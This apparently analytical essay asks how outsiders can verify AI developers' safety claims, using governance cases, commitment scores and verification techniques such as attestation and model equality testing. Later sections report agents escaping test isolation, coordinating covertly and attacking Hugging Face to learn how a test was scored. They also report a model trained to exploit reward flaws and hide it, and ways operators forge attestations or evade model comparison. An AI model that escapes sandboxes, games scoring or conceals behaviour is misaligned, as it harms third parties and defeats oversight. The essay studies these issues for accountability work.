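Economists have estimated a cartel's yearly chance of detection from the start and end dates of convicted cartels. In 1991 Bryant and Eckard studied 184 price-fixing cases that American authorities brought between 1961 and 1988, and estimated the chance at 13% to 17% a year. In 2008 Combe, Monnier and Legal estimated about 13% for cartels that the European Commission had punished. At 15% a year, 44% of cartels would still be undetected after five years and 20% after ten.

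These figures apply only to cartels that were eventually caught. For example, 40 out of 100 cartels might be careless, each with a 15% chance of detection per year, while the other 60 are so discreet that nobody ever finds them. An economist who studied the convicted cartels would correctly estimate 15% for the careless ones, but the authorities would catch only 6% of all the cartels in the first year.

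The record leaves out concealments that succeeded, which is also Hagen's objection to Grimes's leak rate. This omission distorts ideas about what exposes secrets. Volkswagen's case suggests that independent measurement exposes cheating, but any company whose cheating escaped measurement is missing from the comparison. Even the Soviet programme is only partly known. Russia has not released its official records, and Hoffman's documents survive because a Communist Party official kept copies. The military laboratories' work is still largely secret.

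The Andersen study reduces the problem because it allows for cases that were never exposed. Regulators could deliberately set up a similar comparison. Suppose AI developers make 200 specific claims about their safety arrangements in a year, and a regulator intensively investigates 40 chosen at random and finds that six are false. That rate implies about 24 false claims among the other 160. If ordinary scrutiny had exposed only eight of them, it would have caught about a third.

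### How far the cases apply to AI developers

AI developers also divide their work. A company that wants to protect its model weights from thieves has good reason to limit what each employee can see. As a result, an engineer who maintains the release software may not know what executives told the safety board, and a board member may not know which models the staff are using. An inspector should therefore ask who can see enough of the whole process to recognise a breach. At Vector, for instance, 30 people knew much more than the other 4,000.

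Employees at a developer may also own shares. If an engineer's shares are worth $5 million and exposing a breach would halve their value, she would lose $2.5 million by speaking out, even if nobody punished her. Soviet scientists faced far worse punishments, but they had no shares whose price depended on the secret.

Loyalty can discourage disclosure in similar ways in both settings. The KGB told scientists that the enemy was already doing the same work. Staff at an AI developer may believe that a less careful rival will win if their company slows down, and some of them may be right. Someone who believes this could see a skipped safety review as regrettable but necessary, and feel that exposing it would help the rival.

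Other conditions are very different at AI developers. Their employees can resign, and competing companies are eager to hire them. Journalists follow the industry closely. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed could still put their case in public, whereas a Soviet weapons scientist who did anything similar would have risked his life.

Volkswagen's employees had most of these freedoms too, and the secret still lasted seven years. Freedom to leave helps only if the people who leave know about the breach and can support what they say. Journalists and rival carmakers could have measured the cars' emissions at any time, but they had no particular reason to suspect Volkswagen.

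The comparison is least reassuring on physical evidence. Biopreparat needed factories, and Volkswagen sold its cars to the public, so anyone with the right equipment could test one. A developer that secretly lets its staff use an unapproved model leaves nothing comparable to measure outside the company.

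## What happened when AI developers' statements about themselves were tested

AI developers keep most of their systems private, but some of their claims have been tested against evidence they did not choose. Former colleagues of a chief executive have testified about him under oath. A company preparing to sell shares has had to describe who controls it, and a hacking victim has reported an attack that turned out to come from a developer's own AI agents. Some claims held up, at least on paper. Others were mistaken or allegedly false, or the developer openly withdrew them, and a few could not be tested because a document or definition was missing.

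### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. Four days later the company decided to rehire him.

These events tested a claim about how OpenAI was organised. The announcement describes the board as the governing body for all of OpenAI's activities, and the directors did have the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the dismissal last. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced him, has since testified that the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist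 and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, soon signed a letter supporting his return. He later told a court that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026).

The claim that the board could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive was therefore correct on paper but failed in practice. A lawyer who read the company's founding documents in October 2023 could have confirmed it, but to predict what happened in November, she would also have needed to know how many employees would leave with him and who would hire them. Microsoft, a major investor, had a plan to hire them into a new subsidiary, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

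It was harder to establish whether Altman had been candid. In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. By the time OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman was still on the board. WilmerHale was therefore working for a board that had mostly not made the accusation and had to decide whether to keep working with Altman. The review may still be correct, but Tirole's model of the owner, the engineer and the worker is a reason to consider who hired the investigators.

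According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately, but that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had acted within their discretion, although his conduct "did not mandate removal".

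These findings do not settle whether Altman misled the board. The directors could have described their reasons accurately but misjudged him, and dishonest conduct is not always bad enough to require dismissal. The summary does not name any witnesses or cite any documents, so readers who doubt it have no evidence to check.

After an investigation, OpenAI's new board expressed full confidence in Altman and reinstated him as a director. It also created an anonymous hotline for employees to report wrongdoing. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him and then lost their own seats, disagreed with the board about what the investigators had heard. In a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), they wrote that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

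### What witnesses said under oath

A lawsuit revealed much more. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival developer, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that the parties submitted hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and internal notes. Customers and journalists could not have forced the parties to release these documents.

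Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had said in an earlier deposition that it was 52 pages long. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and that doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company.

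OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had once told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass that board, and that this was incorrect. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, the chief executive made a false statement about a safety mechanism to one of the people who would have had to act on it. If the release software had required the board's approval, the model could not have been released without it, whatever Altman told her.

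Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication".

Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with the testimony that portrayed him otherwise. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said there had been "misunderstandings", that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

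A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, so this testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous complaint. But most of the witnesses had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Sutskever also owns a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, which gives him a strong reason not to damage it. Murati's account is more credible because she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to justify dismissing him. However, Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

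Press reports of the testimony also conflict. The Khaleej Times article reports that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk. The court's transcript would be a more reliable source for the exact wording. On the safety board, a written record from the legal team would be even better evidence, because it would not depend on anyone's memory or motives.

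On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a nine-person jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI. The finding concerned only the delay, so the court did not decide who was telling the truth. Associated Press' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported it, adopted it and dismissed the claims. A lawyer for OpenAI said that the verdict exposed the lawsuit as an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and that the company had remained faithful to its mission. Musk's lawyer announced an appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) adds that an antitrust claim about OpenAI's fundraising was still unresolved.

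So neither the ruling nor the testimony settles whether Altman was candid. One sworn witness supports the falsehood Murati alleged, and a general denial covers it. The testimony became public after two and a half years, and only because a billionaire had a reason to pay for the case.

### The unpublished terms of Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has pointed to its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a reason to believe the company will put safety and public benefit ahead of profit. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, compared this claim with the public information about the trust and concluded that outsiders could not tell whether it had any real power.

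Anthropic had disclosed that the trust held a special class of shares, which would let it elect some of the company's directors and, by 2027, a majority of them. It had also disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. But it had not published the Trust Agreement, which contains the details, or said how large the supermajority had to be. It also had not announced whether the trust had elected a director in the autumn of 2023, as planned.

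How easily investors can abolish the trust depends on the size of the supermajority required. Suppose three investors hold 25%, 20% and 15% of the votes. If 60% is enough to change the trust, those three can abolish it together. If 85% is required, either of the two largest investors can block that by voting no. A reader told only that the rule requires "a supermajority" cannot tell which case applies. Even if the investors never use the power, the trustees may avoid decisions that would provoke them.

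AI Lab Watch could think of no way that publishing the percentages would harm Anthropic much, unless they made the trust look weak. Like Milgrom's suspicious buyer, it took Anthropic's silence as evidence that they did. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because investors may have wanted to keep other terms of the agreement private, and lawyers often advise companies to publish as little as possible. Still, neither reason would prevent a company from disclosing a single percentage. AI Lab Watch also suggested letting an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion on it.

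In Anthropic's defence, it has sometimes described the trust as an experiment. A published account by Morley and colleagues, which AI Lab Watch quotes, presents the stockholders' power as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. Some power of this kind is easy to justify, since trustees can also behave badly. AI Lab Watch accepted that other groups might legitimately have authority over the trust and objected only to the secrecy.

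Anthropic's plan to sell shares has since made parts of its governance easier to check. According to press accounts of the 2026 prospectus, the trust now elects a majority of the directors, as Anthropic had promised. AI Lab Watch had worried mainly about large investors such as Amazon and Google, but the founders control most general votes, which suggests that they are the greater concern.

When AI Lab Watch examined the claim that the trust gives Anthropic independent oversight, outsiders could not test it. They can now test more of it, because securities law punishes false statements in a prospectus and investors have a reason to read one. That does not settle whether the trustees would ever defy the founders. OpenAI's board looked strong on paper in 2023, and one commenter on the AI Lab Watch article expected most such structures to work badly in practice even when they look sound.

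### The meaning of "insider"

Readers may be unable to test a developer's policy even when it is published in full. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main published safety policy, sets security requirements that become stricter as models become more dangerous. One level, the ASL-3 standard, requires the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its model weights. The policy lists the attackers this covers, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and "corporate espionage teams".

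Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that Anthropic was breaking this promise. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic promises to protect its weights from corporate espionage teams, and the policy makes no exception for such teams at the companies that host its models.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in many of their data centres, so copies of the weights are on their machines.
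3. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its own espionage team physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore probably not protected against an attacker on its own list.

Habryka worked from public information, such as the regions where cloud customers can use Claude, and nobody had tested Anthropic's security. He thought an actual theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver, though he did not think it was being especially reckless.

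Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in all cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partnerships. Habryka accepted that publishing details could help attackers, but said he remained sceptical because he had only Clinton's word.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, gave a different answer, saying the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope because an amendment in May 2025 had excluded "sophisticated insiders". The policy defines sophisticated insider risk as the risk from an insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, but it does not define "insider". Karnofsky read the word to include people at partner companies with authorised access, and cited an American government security agency's definition in support. Habryka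 thought it plainly meant Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors, and said everyone he had asked outside Anthropic agreed.

On Habryka's reading, about 50 to 100 people would count as sophisticated insiders. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would include 2,000 to 3,000. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be 0.7% with 75 people and 22% with 2,500. Karnofsky disputed the larger number because he doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy's wording covers access to the *systems* that process weights, which is a much larger category.

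This leaves at least three groups that "insider" might describe, and a theft ordered by a cloud company's executive would have a different significance for each:

| People who count as insiders | Does the promise cover this theft? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own employees and contractors | Yes, because the executive is an outsider |
| Anyone with access to machines that process the weights | No, if the executive has such access |
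| Only people with authorised access to the weights | Yes, if the executive lacks authorisation |

Suppose an inspector proves that a cloud company's executive could obtain the weights. She may have shown that Anthropic is breaking its promise under two of these readings, but under the third she has only shown a risk that Anthropic never promised to prevent. Better equipment or more access would not help her decide which reading is right, because Anthropic would first have to say what the word means.

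Although much of Anthropic's security policy was precise, the claim that the company was meeting it therefore could not be tested on the point in dispute. Habryka proposed several remedies, such as an explicit exception for the major cloud providers or a definition of "insider". Karnofsky still thought his reading was natural, but he said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording. He also concluded that including so much specific detail was probably a mistake, since it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter. That conclusion is understandable from a company's point of view, but it is worrying for outsiders because a less detailed policy gives them less to check.

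### A pledge withdrawn in public

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the same policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, by the news site Semafor, reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies instead on roadmaps of planned safety work and published risk reports.

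There is a serious argument for such a condition. If one developer stops and its rivals carry on, companies that care less about safety may build equally dangerous models, and the developer that stopped would lose money and influence. But Anthropic had rivals when it first made the pledge, and a promise to pause is only worth having if the developer keeps it despite these losses.

Anyone could compare the old policy with the new one, and journalists did, so this was not a secret defeat of a commitment mechanism. Customers could leave, employees could object, and legislators could decide that voluntary promises were not enough. The earlier pledge was a lie only if Anthropic already intended to abandon it, and the change itself is not evidence of that.

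An open change can still hurt people who relied on the promise. An engineer may have turned down another job because of the pledge, and a legislator may have voted against a law because she thought companies were restraining themselves. Neither can easily reverse that decision. A rule requiring Anthropic to announce any weakening of the policy a year before it takes effect would have protected them better.

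The change should also affect how much outsiders trust other promises. Suppose an outsider gives a 0.9 chance that a developer will obey its safety policy as written, but only a 0.4 chance that the clause she cares about will still be there when it matters. Her confidence in the protection should be 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. A perfect inspection of the company's current compliance would raise this only to 0.4, so she would learn more by finding out who can amend the policy.

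The new condition is also harder to check than the old one. Outsiders would have to know whether Anthropic has a significant lead, which depends on models that its rivals have not released. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so a comparison of the models then on sale would have left out one of the strongest competitors. People could also disagree about what "significant" means, as they did about "insider".

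### The attack on Hugging Face

The clearest case of an honest mistake concerns software. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from each other and from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

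For about nine days, an OpenAI employee could have wrongly told a regulator, in good faith, that the agents were isolated. The first public evidence that they were not came from the victim. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, knew what their software did.

OpenAI allowed two outside organisations to investigate the incident. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, documented it. METR examined the agents' behaviour, their reasoning and how they worked together. In its August 2026 report, it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

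METR also considered why the agents did it. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored, and less to steal the answers. An outsider could not have learned this from Hugging Face's records, which could show only what reached Hugging Face. Learning it required access to the agents' messages to each other and their reasoning, which OpenAI held.

This kind of investigation explains a breach that somebody has already noticed. It cannot show that no other breaches occurred, because investigators who start with a known attack will look at the systems connected with it. METR called its own work "brief". Someone would have had to search OpenAI's other tests, without knowing what to look for, to find a breach that harmed nobody or whose victim kept quiet.

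OpenAI responded by containing the agents, publishing its own report and pausing part of its training for two weeks. It also found that the agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when they ran with the setup used for the public version of ChatGPT. This is reassuring for ordinary users, but the figure is another of OpenAI's claims about its own software, and it isn't enough to work out how common the behaviour is. If the behaviour occurred in 1 in 1,000 internal runs, it would occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs with the public setup, which could still mean several cases in every million.

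Anthropic had made a similar mistake. Its models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed and got into the systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three organisations were affected and that the misconfigured tests dated back to April, so Anthropic had been wrong about the isolation of its tests for up to three months. The company said the behaviour was unlikely to appear in ordinary use, and METR began investigating this case too. Both companies have promised to let outside assessors work inside them.

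OpenAI says its monitoring flagged a breach within 15 minutes when another of its models got past its network barriers in September. If that is accurate, the company had become much quicker at discovering that its claims about isolation were wrong, but the claims themselves were still not reliable.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

Individual cases attract attention because something went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how developers usually behave. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic study. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing models, protecting model weights and reporting risks. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16.

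Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents contained enough evidence that it had done what the excerpt required, and 0 otherwise. This produced 480 scores, based on information available by the end of 2024. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that companies controlled their results by deciding what to publish.

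The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

The three indicators for that commitment were whether a company had security practices for its weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. These are some of the facts an outsider needs to estimate how many people a secret breach would take. The 16 companies averaged 17%, or about eight of the 48 available points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

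The scores measure public evidence of compliance, which can understate or overstate actual compliance. A company that strictly limits access to its weights but tells nobody how, for fear of helping thieves, would score 0, while one that published an impressive description of its controls and then let them lapse could keep its score of 1. OpenAI's high score reflects what it had published by the end of 2024. The score could not have reflected what Murati later described, because the study counted only companies' own documents and her account came from testimony.

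Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may comply without publishing the evidence. The companies could fairly reply that they had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. They could also object that some commitments did not suit them. A company that mostly uses other people's models has few weights to protect, yet it would still score zero for weight security. Wang and colleagues also make this point, and they recommend that future commitments apply only to companies that do the relevant kind of work.

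Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything, because a company might have taken the same steps without making a promise. The White House created no system for monitoring what the companies did, and much of the original wording was too vague for anyone to judge whether a company had succeeded. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify the evidence needed to show that a company has fulfilled it. They also suggest that companies publish a report after six months describing what they did about each one. A company that published nothing would then be visibly in breach, but readers of a published report would still need some way to check the company's description of its systems against the systems themselves.

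## Checking what the software does

Computer scientists have several ways of comparing a published description of a system with the system itself. Suppose a developer runs a chat service and claims that the model that passed its safety tests answers every request, and that no one can read the conversations. A customer sees only the replies, so to check these claims she needs a way to confirm that the machine handling her messages matches what the developer has published.

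### From source code to program

The developer can begin by publishing its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Anyone who knows the programming language can look for an instruction that saves conversations or sends some requests to a different model. Readers can learn from the code what a server would do if it ran it, but not whether any server runs it.

A program called a compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but people find very hard to read. A developer could publish innocent source code and run a binary made from something else. In 2024, for instance, an engineer discovered a back door in xz Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Part of the malicious code was in the packages that users downloaded but not in the project's public source repository.

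Reproducible builds let outsiders check that the developer's binary was compiled from the source code it published. The developer also publishes the exact versions and settings of its tools, and removes anything that would make two builds differ, such as the time of day or the name of a folder. Anyone can then compile the source code and compare the result with the developer's binary. Comparing their hashes is enough, because changing even one character of a file changes its hash completely. If the hashes match, anyone who has repeated the build, or trusts someone who has, can be confident that the binary came from that source code.

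But everyone who repeats the build has to use a compiler, and the compiler itself could add a back door. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a compiler with two hidden features. When it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password that always worked. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both features to the new version. Thompson could then delete every trace of them from the compiler's source code, and the compiled compiler would keep passing them on. Outsiders who repeated a build with such a compiler would all get the same hash, even if the compiler had added a back door.

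David A. Wheeler published an answer in 2005, which he called diverse double-compiling. To test a suspect compiler, an outsider needs its source code and an unrelated compiler:

1. She compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This gives her a new compiler that should behave as the source code dictates, although its binary looks different because another tool translated it.
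2. She uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. She compares the result with the suspect binary.

If the suspect compiler matches its source code and its makers used it to compile itself, the two files will be identical, because compilers that behave the same way produce the same output from the same input. If it has Thompson's hidden features, the files will differ, because those features are not in the source code. The outsider only has to believe that nobody sabotaged both compilers in the same way. Requiring several independent people to approve a release rests on the same reasoning.

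### A public log of programs

An outsider who has repeated the build still doesn't know whether the developer runs the published program for everyone. The developer might run it for most customers and run a different one for a particular journalist.

A transparency log makes this harder to hide. The log is a public list of hashes, one for each program the developer runs. The developer can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection, because the log's software combines all the entries into a single summary hash. Anyone who kept last month's summary can check that today's list still contains every entry from last month's list. Observers also have to compare summaries, since a dishonest operator could show different lists to different people.

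A log ensures that a developer who runs a harmful program leaves permanent evidence of it, though it doesn't stop the developer from running it. This works only if customers' devices reject any machine whose software is not in the log, so the devices need a way to check what a remote machine is running.

### A signed statement from the chip

Remote attestation is a signed statement by a chip about which software it has loaded. A typical version works as follows:

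1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes the hash of each program before running it.
3. A customer's device sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hashes together. The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer.
4. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes against the public log.
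5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the conversation so that only the software on that machine can decrypt it.

The same method can cover the model. The testers publish the hash of the weights they tested, and the chip includes the hash of the weights it loaded. If the two match, the machine has loaded exactly the model that passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests this kind of check for countries that want to evaluate each other's models.

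The customer's device can repeat these steps with every request, so she doesn't need any expertise. She does have to trust that the manufacturer designed the chip properly and kept its keys safe, and that nobody has tampered with this machine.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a service built on these methods. It handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone or other Apple device can run. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a device sends data only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public append-only log. Apple's engineers cannot log in to these servers remotely, even in an emergency. The servers have no general-purpose logging, so only a fixed set of measurements can leave them. They delete each request after answering it, and restarting a server makes its stored data unreadable.

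Apple also tries to prevent anyone from targeting a particular user. An outside company's relay hides the device's network address, and the system that assigns requests to servers gets no information about who sent them. An attacker who broke into one server could decrypt only a small portion of requests and could not choose whose.

Outsiders can check much of this design. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces tools and documentation for researchers who want to verify the company's claims. Apple also pays for reports of flaws, including up to $1 million for one that lets an attacker run unauthorised code with full privileges, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*. These rewards give skilled outsiders a reason to look, although someone who found such a flaw might be able to sell it elsewhere.

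Under the published design, Apple releases every binary but only part of the source code, so outsiders can't reproduce the whole build and have to study machine instructions instead. Apple promises to release each binary within 90 days of adding it to the log or when an update is available, whichever is sooner. A program could therefore handle requests for almost three months before any outsider could inspect it. The log would preserve the evidence, but users could not take back private messages they had already sent.

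Apple also designs the chips, signs the software and controls the certification of the servers. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the announcement before Apple had released any code. Its review, *PCC* (2024), calls the design excellent on conventional security but warns that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". A phone can verify that Apple has certified a server, but not that Apple was honest in doing so. To reduce this problem, Apple has an unaffiliated observer monitor the inspection of servers when they reach the data centre. Apple acknowledges that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might still extract data from a server while it is in use.

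This degree of privacy also makes monitoring harder. Trail of Bits points out that restricted logs could keep engineers from noticing that a model's performance has declined. A developer that promises to watch for dangerous requests has a bigger problem, because its staff can't read the conversations. It could run an automatic monitor on the protected server and list the monitor's hash in the log, but customers would need to know what triggers an alert and how much of the conversation each alert includes.

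In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia's AI chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. For any component that could leak user data, attestation must rest on technology from at least two independent manufacturers, so breaking one manufacturer's technology should not be enough to defeat it. Apple said it would phase in all the protections during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple was still running its own servers in parallel and planned to publish an updated security guide later in the year.

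### Forged attestations

Some chips can be made to give false attestations, or reports of what software they are running. In 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, the team extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that the stolen keys also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, because it relies on the processor beside them. An operator could run AI work without protection while the customer's device reported that everything was in order.

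Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that Intel believes no update can fix the memory encryption in existing processors. They conclude that customers have to trust whoever runs the data centre.

That condition is reasonable for a hospital renting servers from a cloud company it trusts, but much less so when an outsider is checking the claim of a developer that owns the data centre and can physically reach every machine. To address this, some services are starting to accept attestations only from particular processors known to be in a secure place. If the servers are the developer's own, someone independent would have to guard that place.

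A flaw called Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, did not require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it let a cloud company read its customers' protected memory and forge attestations on certain AMD processors, and that it worked every time. AMD has issued fixes. Its advisory, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and describes the attacker as someone with administrative privileges. A company always has those privileges on its own machines, so the rating understates the danger when that company is the one being checked. In May, AMD (2026) listed further flaws in the same protection, one rated 8.5.

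Neither team reported an attack on Apple's service. But its servers in Google's data centres use the kind of Intel and Nvidia technology that TEE.fail defeated, which is why a second manufacturer's attestation is useful. However, Google makes one of the security chips in these data centres and also runs them, so the arrangement may protect users better against a thief than against Google.

### Comparing the public model with the tested one

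If a developer offers no attestation, outsiders can still check whether it has switched models by comparing answers. A tester collects many answers from the model that passed the safety tests. She then sends the same prompts to the public service and calculates how likely the differences would be if both sets of answers came from one model. She needs many answers because most models choose their words partly at random.

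Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a borderline question 60% of the time and a substitute answers "yes" 50% of the time. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 400 answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the switch. If the substitute answers "yes" 59% of the time, she needs about 38,000 from each. She can detect a difference with far fewer answers per question by combining many questions, but only if the models differ on the questions she chose.

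Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a more sophisticated version in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those produced by the weights Meta had released. They could do this because anyone can download those weights. For a secret model, somebody independent would have to keep either access to the tested version or a large sample of its answers.

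A different pattern doesn't prove dishonesty. Companies often store weights less precisely to save money, or add instructions that change a model's tone. Such changes may be harmless, but they mean the customer is using a system the testers didn't test. The developer should state in advance which changes would require a new test.

Comparing answers is also a poor way to check that every request goes to the approved model. If the developer sends 1% of requests to another model, a tester who makes 100 requests has a 37% chance of missing it. Even if she reaches it once or twice, those answers probably won't stand out. The service could also detect the tester's account and give it the approved model, much as Volkswagen's cars detected official tests. The tester should therefore use ordinary accounts and make her requests look like those of other customers.

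### Proving that a program is correct

Matching a program to its source code doesn't show that the source code does what its programmers intended. Testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. In formal verification, people write a precise specification of what a program must do and prove mathematically that the program meets it for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof. Engineers have verified some important software this way, including seL4 (the core of an operating system) and CompCert (a compiler). The method takes a lot of work and suits small, critical programs best. The part of a release system that checks for the safety board's approval would be a good candidate.

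The program that checks the proof may contain errors. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for bugs in such programs, and found seven ways to make a well-known one, Rocq, accept a proof of something false. Rocq's developers fixed them. Another system, Lean, lets independently written checkers examine the same proof. A false proof would then have to get past several programs with different flaws, which is similar to Wheeler's use of an unrelated compiler.

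A correct proof can also establish the wrong thing. Suppose an engineer proves that the release software never publishes a model without a valid signature from the safety board. If the specification doesn't require the signature to be for that model, the software could reuse the board's signature for one model to release every later one. The proof would still be correct, and the checker would accept it. Somebody who understands the promise therefore has to read the specification and look for what it leaves out.

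This is far harder for an AI model, because nobody knows how to express "this model is honest" or "this model would not help an executive deceive the board" as a mathematical statement about billions of weights.

### What the weights don't reveal

If every earlier check succeeds, a customer knows that a server is running exactly the weights that passed the safety tests. The model she is using will then behave as the tested model does, as long as it receives the same instructions. But the tests covered only some situations, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will do in a new one by reading its weights, as an expert often can by reading a program's source code. If an insider had trained the model to favour his interests in rare circumstances, the tests could miss this, and attestation would confirm only that the customer was using the same sabotaged model that had been tested.

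Researchers have planted such behaviour in models to measure how well auditors find it. In an early auditing game, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered its objective without being told what to look for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed.

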